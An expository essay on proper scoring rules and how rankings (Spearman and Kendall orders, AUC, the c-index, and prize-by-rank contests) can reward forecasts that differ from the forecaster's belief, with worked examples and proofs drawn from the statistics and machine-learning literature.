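# Why scoring rules built on rankings reward dishonest forecasts from people and AI systems

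## Proper scoring rules and the ways a ranking can enter a score

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a probability forecast and the eventual outcome and returns a number measuring how good the forecast was. Weather services have used such formulas since the mid-twentieth century, and forecasting websites now use them to grade the public's forecasts. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (both explained below), according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Statisticians and machine-learning engineers also use scoring rules to fit and compare models.

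Scoring influences forecasts because people and training procedures optimize for the score. Ideally, a forecaster trying to maximize their score would report exactly what they believe. Rankings can give them a reason to report something else, sometimes even when the underlying scoring formula is sound.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a note from the US Weather Bureau, described forecasters "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather. He proposed a score based on squared errors, where lower is better, and tried it on ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who gave a 0.3 chance every time would have scored 0.42. Someone who tried to beat the score by reporting only zeros and ones, without the skill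 to justify them, was in Brier's words "fooling nobody but himself". A score that gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs is now called "proper". Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the general idea back at least to I. J. Good in 1952.

### One yes-or-no event

An event either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0). The forecaster believes it will happen with probability p and submits a number r, called the report, which may differ from p.

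The forecaster chooses r before knowing the outcome, so they can only compare reports by expected score, which is the score if the event happens, weighted by p, plus the score if it does not, weighted by 1 − p. A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report has a better expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The Brier score for such an event is (y − r)², and lower is better. Its expected value is

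p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Multiplying out gives r² − 2pr + p, which is the same as

p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster can do nothing about p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is the price of misreporting. It is zero at r = p and positive everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The price of a small misreport is also very small: a forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.75 gives up 0.0025 in expectation, so even a modest outside reward could outweigh it. (The original 1950 formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.)

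Without the square, the score is the absolute error, |y − r|, and its expected value is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, or p + (1 − 2p)r. This is a straight line in r, so unless it is flat, its lowest point is at 0 or 1. For a belief of 0.7, the line is 0.7 − 0.4r, which falls until r reaches 1. The expected error is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) state the general result that the best report is 0 for any belief below one half and 1 for any belief above it. At exactly one half, every report does equally well.

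This mistake is easy to make because the absolute error looks like the more natural of the two measures, and machine-learning researchers do use it to assess classifiers. It is also hard to spot, because the fault shows only when a forecaster reports a probability they don't believe. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) point out in *Properization* that an honest forecaster expects the same absolute error as Brier score, 2p(1 − p), if the Brier score is summed over both categories.

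The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: log r if the event happens and log(1 − r) if it does not. Higher is better. Its expected value is p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r), with slope p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p. So the log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. A report of 1 for an event that does not happen scores minus infinity, whereas the Brier penalty is at most 1.

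For a belief of 0.7, the three scores compare as follows (with natural logarithms):

| Report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected absolute error (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −∞ |

A report of r incurs a penalty of S₁(r) if the event happens and S₀(r) if it does not. An honest report can be best only if the expected gain from a small change in r under one outcome equals the expected loss under the other. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that this requires the ratio of slopes S₀′/S₁′ to equal −r/(1 − r) at every r. The Brier and log scores meet this condition, but the absolute error meets it only at r = 1/2 because its ratio is always −1.

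Many other scores are also proper. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild conditions, every strictly convex function of the probabilities generates a strictly proper score. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, keeps it proper, but weighting it by the outcome can make it improper. Suppose an organiser considers events that happen more important and doubles the Brier penalty for them. A forecaster whose belief is 0.7 then does best by reporting 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. Brehmer and Gneiting give the general version for continuous quantities, where the best report is the forecaster's belief reweighted by the organiser's weights.

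Finally, a score can be proper without being strictly proper. The zero-one score gives a point only if the outcome the forecaster rated most likely happens. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability expects the same score from reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99, because each report earns a point with probability 0.7. The honest report maximizes the expected score, but so does every other report above 0.5.

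### Forecasts that summarise a belief

The zero-one score in effect uses only the forecaster's favourite. A favourite is a summary of a belief, as is a single figure for next year's inflation or a predicted order of finish. None of these summaries is a probability, so the definition of "proper" does not apply to them directly, and they need a companion definition.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) calls a score consistent for a particular summary, such as the mean or the median, if reporting that summary truthfully gives the best expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error for the median. An organiser who asks only for "a forecast" and picks the score afterwards therefore cannot expect a meaningful result. The organiser has to either name the summary or disclose the score in advance so that the forecaster can work out which summary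 it favours.

In Gneiting's simulation, three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process that generates the prices and reports the mean of the correct distribution each day. The optimist always says 5 and the pessimist always says 0.05. Under squared error the statistician wins with 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist beats the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. Under relative error, which divides the absolute error by the forecast, the optimist wins. The statistician has the best information but loses on these two scores because the mean minimizes expected squared error, not expected absolute or relative error. A forecaster with the same information who reports the median has an absolute error of 0.86, lower than any of the three.

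This also explains why absolute error behaves oddly on yes-or-no events. If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, the median of its 0-or-1 outcome is 1, so a report of 1 is a truthful median but a badly wrong probability. Absolute error is therefore suitable when forecasters are asked for a median, but improper when they are asked for a probability.

An order can be a summary in the same sense. Byrne (2016), in *A note on the use of empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, extends consistency to forecasts of any form, including an order of several events from least to most probable. Some summaries have no strictly consistent score. Gneiting's example is conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk. So we have to prove case by case whether a given score rewards an honest order.

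### Orders, probabilities judged by order, and prizes by rank

In forecasting, "ranking" can refer to at least three different arrangements, which fail for different reasons. One invented example can illustrate them all.

Three AI labs, A, B and C, will each have a model on a public leaderboard at the end of the year. Lab A will finish first if its new model ships in time and last if it doesn't. A forecaster gives probability 0.40 to the final order A, B, C, probability 0.35 to B, C, A, and probability 0.25 to C, B, A. The chances of finishing first are therefore 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C.

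**The report is an order.** Someone asks the forecaster to rank the labs. The order by chance of finishing first is A, B, C, which is also the most likely final order. The order by average finishing place is B, C, A, with averages of 1.65, 2.15 and 2.2, so the likeliest winner comes last. Both orders are truthful summaries of the same belief, so there is no fact about whether the forecaster has answered honestly until someone specifies which one they want. Suppose the request is for the order by chance of winning, but the score adds up squared distances between predicted and actual places, as the Spearman score does. The honest answer A, B, C then has an expected penalty of 4.1, while B, C, A has one of 2.9, so the forecaster does better by misreporting. The question of which summary the score rewards also arises for the Kendall score, which counts pairs in the right order.

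**The report is a set of probabilities, but only their order counts.** The forecaster now submits a chance of finishing first for each lab, and the organiser grades the submission by AUC. This is the share of pairs, each made up of one event that happened and one that did not, in which the event that happened had the higher probability. The honest report scores 1 if A wins, one half if B wins and zero if C wins, so its expected score is 0.575. Reports of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 or of 0.34, 0.335 and 0.325 have the same expected score, because they put the labs in the same order. Byrne notes that any transformation that preserves the order preserves the score, so a score of this kind can never be strictly proper for the probabilities. That is sometimes acceptable, since such a score can compare systems whose outputs are not probabilities. However, it does not measure calibration, that is, whether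 events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

The Brier score does distinguish these reports. When there are several possible outcomes, it adds up the squared differences between each outcome's reported probability and 1 if that outcome happened or 0 if it didn't. The honest report has an expected score of 0.655, and the wildly overconfident one has an expected score of about 1.16.

**A proper score grades the probabilities, and the prize goes to the entrant with the best score.** Under the same Brier score, the forecaster now faces a rival who has submitted 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for A, B and C. The forecaster knows this but still believes the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Reporting them honestly beats the rival if B or C finishes first, which the forecaster thinks has probability 0.60. The forecaster could instead move 0.15 from C to A and report 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The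 penalty would then be 0.335 against the rival's 0.38 if A wins, and 0.735 against 0.78 if B wins. The forecaster would lose the prize only if C wins, so the chance of winning it rises to 0.75. Although the expected Brier score worsens from 0.655 to 0.70, the forecaster has no reason to care because only the ranking determines who gets the prize.

The Brier score in that example would still reward honesty if the organiser paid each entrant according to their own score. But Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) observe in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that such payments are rare outside experimental labs, and that most real forecasting settings are competitions that reward only the highest-ranked entrants. Entrants in these competitions want the best chance of being selected, which is a different goal from the best expected score. Switching from the Brier score to the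 log score would not fix this, because the problem lies in how the organiser turns scores into rewards.

Even when every forecaster is honest, their ranking depends partly on which proper score the organiser chooses. A forecaster with the correct probabilities will come out ahead in the long run under any strictly proper score. But real forecasters are all imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is.

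A single contest can combine these arrangements. If a machine-learning competition grades entries by AUC and gives its prize to the top of the leaderboard, the grade depends on the order of the probabilities and not their size, and the prize rewards beating rivals. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other.

### Misreporting without deceit

A report is dishonest here if it differs from the forecaster's belief, whatever the motive. Meteorologists have often used "hedging" for any such difference, and Jolliffe and Stephenson define it that way. It is clearer to use "hedging" only for reports less extreme than the belief, and "extremising" for reports closer to 0 or 1 than the belief.

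The neutral definition matters most for software, which can learn to give wrong probabilities without having an audience or wishing to mislead one. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how statisticians fit a model by choosing the parameters with the lowest average penalty on past data. With the log score, this is maximum likelihood, the standard method of classical statistics. If the score is strictly proper and the model is flexible enough, the fit approaches the true probabilities as the data grow. With an improper score, the same procedure converges just as reliably on the wrong probabilities. For example, if a model outputs a single number r for a class of events, 70% of which happen, and is trained on absolute error, its average loss is 0.7 − 0.4r. Raising r always lowers this loss, so training ends at r = 1.

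One could object that such a model has no belief to misreport, since it never held 0.7, and that seems partly right. Belief and report are easiest to tell apart when they exist separately, as when a developer takes a well-calibrated model and pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1 before entering them in a contest. For a system trained on the flawed score from the start, "belief" has to mean something looser, namely the probability that its information supports and that the same system would have learned to report under a strictly proper score.

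## Proofs about forecasts that are themselves rankings

A forecaster who thinks several final orders are possible has to combine them into a single ranking to submit. There is more than one sensible way to do this, and the common scores for predicted orders reward different ways.

### Which order each score rewards

In a simpler version of the example with three AI labs, the forecaster gives probability 0.60 to the final order A, B, C and 0.40 to B, C, A. An organiser could grade the predicted order in at least five ways. A top-pick score gives a point if the predicted winner finishes first, regardless of the other places. An exact-match score gives a point only if the whole order is right. The other three are the Kendall tau score, the Spearman score and the footrule, which resembles Spearman but adds up the distances between predicted and actual places without squaring them.

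The top-pick score rewards putting A first, since A wins with probability 0.60. On the other four scores, the three orders worth considering compare as follows:

| Report | Chance of an exact match (higher is better) | Expected correct pairs, Kendall (higher is better) | Expected footrule distance (lower is better) | Expected squared distance, Spearman (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
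| B, A, C | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B, C, A | 0.40 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

Three of these scores favour A, B, C. Spearman favours B, A, C, which the forecaster is certain will not happen.

The reason is that Spearman rewards ranking the labs by average finishing place, as Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues prove in *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences*. Under this belief the averages are 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C. The expected squared distance of any report is the sum of two parts. The first is the spread of the actual places around their averages, which is 1.44 here whatever the forecaster submits. The second is the sum over the labs of the squared gap between reported place and average place, which is 0.56 for B, A, C and 0.96 for A, B, C. Sorting the labs by average place always minimizes this second part, just as the mean minimizes expected squared error for a single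 number.

The footrule doesn't square differences in place, so the best order depends on each lab's median place instead of its mean. A's median place is first, B's is second and C's is third, so the best order is A, B, C. When two labs have the same median place, which can happen in other cases, the best order is a compromise.

B, A, C is a defensible answer because every lab finishes within one place of its forecast position, whichever of the two possible orders comes true, whereas A, B, C could be wrong about A by two places. But anyone who reads B, A, C as a prediction of the winner will expect B to win, though the forecaster thinks A is more likely to.

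Suppose each possible final order is a ballot, weighted by its probability. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that the best order for Spearman is then the result of a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival ranked below it. Voting theorists know well that a Borda count can fail to elect a candidate who beats every rival head to head. A is such a candidate here, because it finishes ahead of each of B and C with probability 0.60.

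Exact match and Kendall agree on this belief, but for different reasons, and a second belief separates them. Suppose the forecaster gives probability 0.35 to A, B, C, probability 0.33 to B, C, A and probability 0.32 to C, B, A. Exact match rewards A, B, C, the likeliest single order. The top-pick score also rewards putting A first. For Kendall, the expected number of correct pairs is just the sum of the probabilities that each pair is in the right order:

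- B finishes ahead of C with probability 0.35 + 0.33 = 0.68.
- B finishes ahead of A with probability 0.33 + 0.32 = 0.65.
- C finishes ahead of A with probability 0.33 + 0.32 = 0.65.

The order B, C, A puts every pair in its more likely order and has an expected 1.98 correct pairs, compared with 1.38 for A, B, C. So a forecaster with this belief should put A first under one score and last under another. Spearman and the footrule have the same best order as Kendall in this case.

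The more likely order within each pair can't always be combined into one ranking. If the forecaster gives probability one third to each of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability two thirds. Every ranking contradicts at least one of these beliefs. Under Kendall, each of the three orders the forecaster considers possible has 5/3 expected correct pairs, and each of the other three has 4/3. Under Spearman, all six orders tie with an expected squared distance of 4, because every lab has an average place of 2.

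The scores also differ in what a forecaster has to know to find the best order. Pairwise probabilities are enough for Spearman, because a lab's average place is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival finishes ahead of it. They are also enough for Kendall, but not for exact match. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz, in *Ranking by Pairwise Comparison*, give two different beliefs about three items that produce identical pairwise probabilities. Software that learns only by comparing items two at a time therefore loses the information needed to pick the most likely complete order. In their example, the order that such software would submit for Spearman has probability 0 under one belief and 0.1 under the other, although another order has probability 0.5 under both.

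The best Kendall order can be hard to find even when the forecaster knows the pairwise probabilities. With three labs the forecaster can check all six orders, but with ten there are more than 3.6 million. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, show that it is NP-hard even with only four rankings to reconcile, so a forecaster whose belief is split evenly between four long orders may be unable to find the best answer. They suggest using the best footrule order instead, which a computer can find quickly and which has at most twice the minimum expected number of wrong pairs. Hüllermeier and colleagues add that the difficulty matters less in their setting, where the lists are usually short.

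### When an order has a strictly consistent score

Each of these scores is consistent for some summary of the belief. Strict consistency also requires every report other than the truthful one to score worse. Werner (2022), in *Elicitability of Instance and Object Ranking*, studies when a predicted order can have a strictly consistent score, and finds that ties can prevent it.

Suppose the forecaster is certain that labs A and B will tie for first place, with C behind them. The orders A, B, C and B, A, C are both correct. If the forecaster must submit a single order without ties, the standard scores reward both equally, but neither order shows the tie. Werner shows that this rules out strict consistency whenever ties are possible and the report must be a single order, because several orders are optimal and a single report can't include them all.

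Werner's remedy is to let the forecaster report ties. Each possible pattern of clear orderings and ties becomes a category, and the forecaster names one. With three labs there are 13 patterns: six orders without ties, six with one tied pair, and one in which all three labs tie. Predicting an order is then a classification problem with a finite number of classes, and he shows that a strictly consistent score exists for it. The simplest such score gives one point for naming the right pattern, so the forecaster gets the highest expected score by naming the most probable one.

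This settles whether a strictly consistent score can exist, but the most probable pattern may still be a poor summary. Ten labs have more than 100 million possible patterns, so even the most probable one could have a tiny probability, and it might put first a lab with little chance of winning. An organiser who cares about average places or pairwise comparisons still has to choose a score that matches. Asking for each lab's chance of finishing in each place would avoid that choice, but forecasters would have to give a much longer report.

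### Ranking yes-or-no events by probability

In many ranking tasks, the outcome is a set of yes-or-no events rather than an order. For example, a bank ranks borrowers by their chance of default, and each borrower then either defaults or does not. The honest order runs from the most probable event to the least probable, but AUC, the usual score for the task, can reward a different order.

Byrne proves this with four events and three possible scenarios:

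| Scenario | Probability | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | First and second |
| 2 | 7/16 | Third only |
| 3 | 1/16 | Fourth only |

The first and second events each have probability 1/2, the third has 7/16 and the fourth 1/16. An honest forecaster therefore ties the first two at the top, followed by the third and then the fourth. In scenario 1 this order ranks all four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. In scenario 2 it ranks only one of three pairs correctly, because it places two events that didn't happen above the one that did. In scenario 3 it ranks no pairs correctly. The order's expected AUC is 1/2 + 7/48 = 31/48.

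If the forecaster now moves the third event to the top, they order only two of the four pairs correctly in scenario 1, but all three in scenario 2. The expected AUC is 1/4 + 7/16 = 33/48. The forecaster scores better by claiming that the third event is more probable than the first, which they don't believe.

The fault arises because AUC divides the number of correct pairs by the number of available pairs, which is the number of events that happened times the number that did not. Scenario 1 has 2 × 2 = 4 pairs and scenario 2 has 1 × 3 = 3, so a correct pair adds 1/4 to the AUC in scenario 1 and 1/3 in scenario 2. The third event happens in scenario 2, and the extra weight is enough to rank it above two slightly more probable events.

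The problem goes away if the organiser counts correct pairs without dividing. The expected count is then 39/16 for the honest order and 37/16 for the false one. Byrne proves that this undivided count, known as the Mann–Whitney statistic, always rewards ranking by probability. *An efficient reduction of ranking to classification* (2007) notes that a divided and an undivided ranking loss agree up to a constant when there is one fixed truth, but can differ in expectation when there are several possible truths, as there always are for a forecaster. The agreement under one fixed truth may be why the flaw is easy to miss when AUC is calculated afterwards on a single set of results.

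Byrne also gives conditions under which ordinary AUC rewards the honest order. It does so if the forecaster knows in advance how many events will happen, because the denominator is then the same in every scenario. For example, exactly one lab can finish first, so AUC rewards honestly ranking the labs by their chance of winning. The organizers of a contest on the platform Kaggle met this condition by telling entrants that exactly half of the 8,960 possible links in a social network were real.

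It is also enough for the forecaster to regard the events as independent. Byrne rightly calls this somewhat unrealistic. It means that learning how 99 events turned out would not change the person's forecast for the hundredth. Someone forecasting whether loans will default can't think that way if they are unsure whether a recession is coming.

A weaker condition covers some of these cases. Suppose the events would be independent if the forecaster knew some hidden factor, such as the state of the economy. AUC still rewards honesty if the order of the probabilities is the same whatever that factor turns out to be. Byrne's second counterexample shows what can happen if the order changes. There are 100 events, ten of which share a feature, and the forecaster is evenly split between two models:

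| | Probability for the ten events with the feature | Probability for the other ninety |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Average of the two | 0.675 | 0.70 |

The honest order puts the ninety events first and has an expected AUC of 0.496, compared with 0.504 for the reverse order. Under model B only nine or ten events are likely to fail, so there are far fewer pairs than under model A and each pair counts for more. Expected AUC therefore favors model B's order even though the forecaster gives both models equal weight.

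A gap of 0.008 is small, and this example needed two models that disagree sharply. Byrne acknowledges this, and suspects that some realistic limit on the dependence between events would be enough to make AUC proper. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) again finds that truthful ranking can fail under AUC when events are dependent. These proofs don't show how often it fails by enough to matter in practice.

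### Why AUC cannot reward calibration

AUC gives forecasters no reason to report honest probabilities, even when it rewards the honest order, because any change that preserves the order also preserves the score. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) adds the qualification that merging different values can change the score, because it creates ties.

AUC can miss very large distortions. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) took success probabilities from records of AI agents and rescaled them in five ways, one of which compressed them all into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. It kept the order used for AUC fixed, so AUC could not change. A logarithmic score varied by 5.7 nats (units of the natural logarithm) across the five versions.

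Some users deal with this limitation on what AUC can measure by reporting other scores as well, but a contest that scores only by AUC leaves it unaddressed. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) grades its forecasts of when the rains will start by AUC, the Brier score and the ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score for ordered categories.

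### Predicting who will have an event first

Medical forecasts are harder to grade because patients have events at different times. A model might estimate each patient's risk of dying within ten years, and researchers often grade these estimates with the concordance index, or c-index. They take pairs of patients in which one is known to have had the event before the other, and calculate how often the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had it first, counting ties as half. The index is very common in medicine, and *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) uses a version of it for AI models.

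Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018) prove in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks* that the c-index can rank a wrong model above the true one. In a made-up example, 60% of one group of patients die in the first year and the rest survive the decade, while 65% of a second group die in the tenth year and the rest survive. The second group has the higher ten-year risk, so an honest forecast ranks it higher. In a pair with one patient from each group, the patient from the first group dies first with probability 0.60. The patient from the second group dies first only if the other survives the decade and they themselves die in the tenth year, which happens with probability 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.26. Among such pairs with at least one death, the honest ranking is right only 30% of the time (0.26 out of 0.86), compared with 70% for the reverse ranking.

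The c-index compares predicted risks with the order of the deaths, but a ten-year risk is the chance that a patient dies within ten years, regardless of when. Blanche and colleagues construct a population in which everyone has the same one-year risk, about 63%, but a marker affects when events occur. Because the true one-year risks are all equal, their c-index is 50%, the same as guessing. A standard Cox model, which assumes that the ratio between patients' moment-to-moment risks stays constant over time, uses the marker and gets 61.9%. Someone choosing by c-index would therefore pick the Cox model over the true risks.

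This can't happen if patients' hazards stay in the same order at all times, because the true risks then achieve the best possible c-index. A hazard is the rate at which the event occurs among people who haven't yet had it. But this is a condition on the real world, and researchers can't fully verify it from their data. Checking that their own model satisfies it doesn't help, because the Cox model satisfies it by construction and still received a misleadingly high score.

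Blanche and colleagues recommend a time-dependent AUC, which compares only patients who had the event by the deadline with patients who did not. In the made-up case, it counts the pairs in which exactly one of the two dies within ten years. The honest order ranks 55% of these pairs correctly (0.26 out of 0.47), so it beats the reverse order. In the constructed population, the true risks and the Cox model each score 50%. The proof that the true risks always do best assumes that patients are independent draws from a population, so it avoids the dependence between events that causes Byrne's problem.

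The choice between the two measures also matters on real data. In one data set, Blanche and colleagues used blood clotting time to predict which patients would die or need a transplant. Its time-dependent AUC at eight years was close to 50%, which made it almost useless at that horizon, but judged by the c-index, it seemed to have some predictive value at every horizon they tried.

Gandy and Matcham (2023), in *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk*, correct the c-index for models that predict how risk changes over time. They prove that the true model gets the best possible concordance if and only if the index orders people as the hazard does at the time of the first event in each pair. The researcher therefore compares two patients' predicted hazards, or immediate risks, at the moment one of them has the event, rather than their overall risks.

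They tested this on 100 simulated data sets of 2,000 people in two groups. One group's hazard stayed at 0.5, while the other's started at zero and kept rising, so the two crossed. They compared the true model with three wrong ones. An index popular in deep learning, which compares predicted survival probabilities at the time of the first event, never gave the true model the top score. The true model averaged 0.53 on it, and two of the wrong ones averaged 0.57. The repaired index, which compares hazards instead, gave the true model the top score in 98 of the 100 data sets, but one of the wrong models tied with it every time. That model's hazard for the second group was ten times too high after the crossing point, but the two groups were still in the right order. The repaired index therefore rewards the right order of hazards but does not measure whether their size is right, just as AUC does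 not measure calibration.

Gandy and Matcham chose these conditions to show that the failure is possible, and they say further studies are needed to learn how typical it is. They also show that it can affect training. They trained DeepHit, a neural network that predicts survival times, on simulated patients from two groups whose hazards swapped halfway through. Its training loss included a term that imitated the popular index. The trained network predicted that the groups' accumulated risks would cross at step 7, several steps too early, because the loss penalised correct predictions on some pairs. When a hazard-based term was used instead, the network's predictions followed the true pattern, apart from some noise. For software, the first result counts as misreporting because the score led the network away from the answer that the data supported.

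### Are these scores improper, or is the question missing?

A defender of these scores could say that none of them rewards dishonesty. Spearman is consistent for the order of average places, so a forecaster who submits B, A, C is truthfully reporting that order, even though the organiser didn't ask for it. Gneiting makes the same point about single-number forecasts. In slides from a talk, Gneiting (2012) quotes an earlier version of this point from Murphy and Daan, who assumed in 1985 that forecasters receive a "directive" telling them which summary to report.

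For predicted orders of finish, the defence holds if the organiser announces the score in advance. A forecaster who knows that the score is Spearman can submit B, A, C in good faith, and a reader who also knows this will not mistake B for the favourite. The order does harm when the organiser asks for the most likely winner, or doesn't specify what the order should represent, and the reader has to guess what it means.

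The defence also works for some uses of AUC. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) explains that lenders and regulators care most about the order of customers by risk, because it determines each customer's rating class and therefore their interest rates and fees. AUC directly measures how well a model orders customers, but the paper also reports four other measures to cover calibration and the rarity of defaults. Similarly, Blanche and colleagues accept that the c-index may be valuable when the aim is to predict the order in which events occur, but they object to using it to judge predicted risks at a fixed deadline.

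The defence is weaker for Byrne's four events. The false order correctly ranks the events by probability if each scenario is first given a weight of one divided by its number of pairs, but it is hard to think of anyone who would want that ranking. A score needs to reward a summary that somebody can name and use. Without that requirement, the same argument could excuse every improper score, including absolute error for probabilities, because any score is consistent for whatever report maximises it.

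AUC fails even the defender's test when events resolve one at a time and the forecaster sees each outcome before placing the next event in the order. Byrne shows that a forecaster who knows nothing can then get a perfect score by placing each new event below all the events that have happened and above all those that have not. For example, they report 0.5 for the first event, which happens, then 0.4 for the second, which does not, then 0.45 for the third. Whether or not the third event happens, every event that happened still ranks above every event that did not, so the AUC stays at 1. These reports depend only on past outcomes, not on the forecaster's beliefs, so the score cannot be read as an answer to any question about those beliefs.

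## Proofs about contests that pay by rank

As the example with three AI labs showed, an entrant who wants the best chance of a prize may do better by misreporting, even under a proper score. How far and in which direction they should move from their belief depends on their rivals and the number of events.

### One event and one rival

Suppose two forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever has the lower Brier penalty. One believes an event has a 0.70 chance of happening and knows that the other has reported 0.75. An honest report of 0.70 is closer to 0 than the rival's, so it wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the forecaster thinks has probability 0.30. A report of 0.76 is closer to 1, so it wins if the event happens, which the forecaster thinks has probability 0.70. Reporting 0.76 instead of 0.70 raises the forecaster's expected Brier penalty by (0.76 − 0.70)² = 0.0036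 but more than doubles their chance of winning.

Here it matters only whether the report is above or below 0.75. Reports of 0.76 and 1 are equally good, and 0.70 does no better than 0. If the rival had reported 0.65, an honest report of 0.70 would have been fine, because it would have been on the right side.

Usually the forecaster has to guess what the rival will report. Let F(r) be the probability that the rival reports less than r, and suppose the rival's report carries no information about the event. A forecaster with belief p who reports r then wins with probability

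pF(r) + (1 − p)(1 − F(r)) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)F(r).

If p is above one half, the chance of winning never falls as r rises, so a report of 1 is at least as good as any other. If the rival is equally likely to report any number between 0 and 1, then F(r) = r and the chance of winning is one minus the expected absolute error. The prize in effect replaces the Brier score with the absolute error, which is improper. A report of 1 is also at least as good as any other against an informed rival, as long as a higher report from the rival would make the forecaster think the event more likely.

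Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, one that picks the winner without randomness, can make honesty strictly best for every belief. With one event and the rivals' reports held fixed, a report either always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible reports, so many of them must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster whose honest report is one of these has the same chance of winning with any of the others. This is why their own contest design picks the winner by lottery.

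### A prize on top of a score

Entrants may care about their score as well as the prize. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model two forecasters who report on one event. Each cares about a weighted mix of a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. They show that a competitive forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, whether the rival is honest or also competing.

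A simplified version with the Brier score gives a feel for how much. Let w be the weight on the bonus and 1 − w the weight on the score. Suppose each forecaster thinks the other's belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and is no guide to the outcome. Against an honest rival, the forecaster then wants to maximise

−(1 − w)(r − p)² + w(2p − 1)r,

and the best report is r = 1/2 + (p − 1/2)/(1 − w), or the nearest limit if this falls outside 0 and 1. A forecaster who believes 0.7 reports 0.75 if w is 0.2, 0.9 if w is 0.5, and 1 if w is 0.6 or more. Even a small bonus is enough to move the report.

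If the rival exaggerates too, the rival's reports are more spread out, so a small exaggeration overtakes fewer of them. In equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing strategy alone, a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 reports about 0.74 instead of 0.75 when w is 0.2. But forecasters with beliefs above about 0.87 all report 1, because if they reported slightly less, they would lose to everyone who reported 1 whenever the event happened.

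A reader who knows w can undo much of this distortion. For example, if a forecaster faces an honest rival and w is 0.2, the reader can convert a report of 0.75 back into a belief of 0.70. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who adjusts properly can still be well calibrated. A decision maker who takes the reports at face value will seem overconfident, as will the forecasters, because in this example events reported at 0.75 happen only 70% of the time.

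To make the adjustment, the reader has to know how much each forecaster cares about winning, which is hard to observe. The adjustment also can't distinguish between beliefs that lead to the same report. A report of 1 could come from any belief above 0.87 in the equilibrium just described, or from any belief above one half if the forecaster cares only about the prize.

### When every entrant plays to win

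*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) studies the usual contest, in which the forecaster with the best total Brier score wins and ties are broken at random. In the paper's main example, one forecaster knows the true probability of each event, while the others have no information and believe every event has a probability of one half.

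In equilibrium with one event and two forecasters, the informed forecaster reports certainty in the more likely outcome, and the uninformed one tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1. Suppose the event's true probability is 0.7. Half the time both report 1 and tie, and the other half the informed forecaster wins with probability 0.7, so the informed forecaster's overall chance of winning is 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60. If both reported honestly, it would be 0.70. By pretending to be certain, the uninformed forecaster raises their own chance from 0.30 to 0.40. With more entrants the strategies stay the same, but knowledge gives a smaller advantage. Among ten entrants, the informed one wins about 14% of the time, compared with just under 10% for each of the others.

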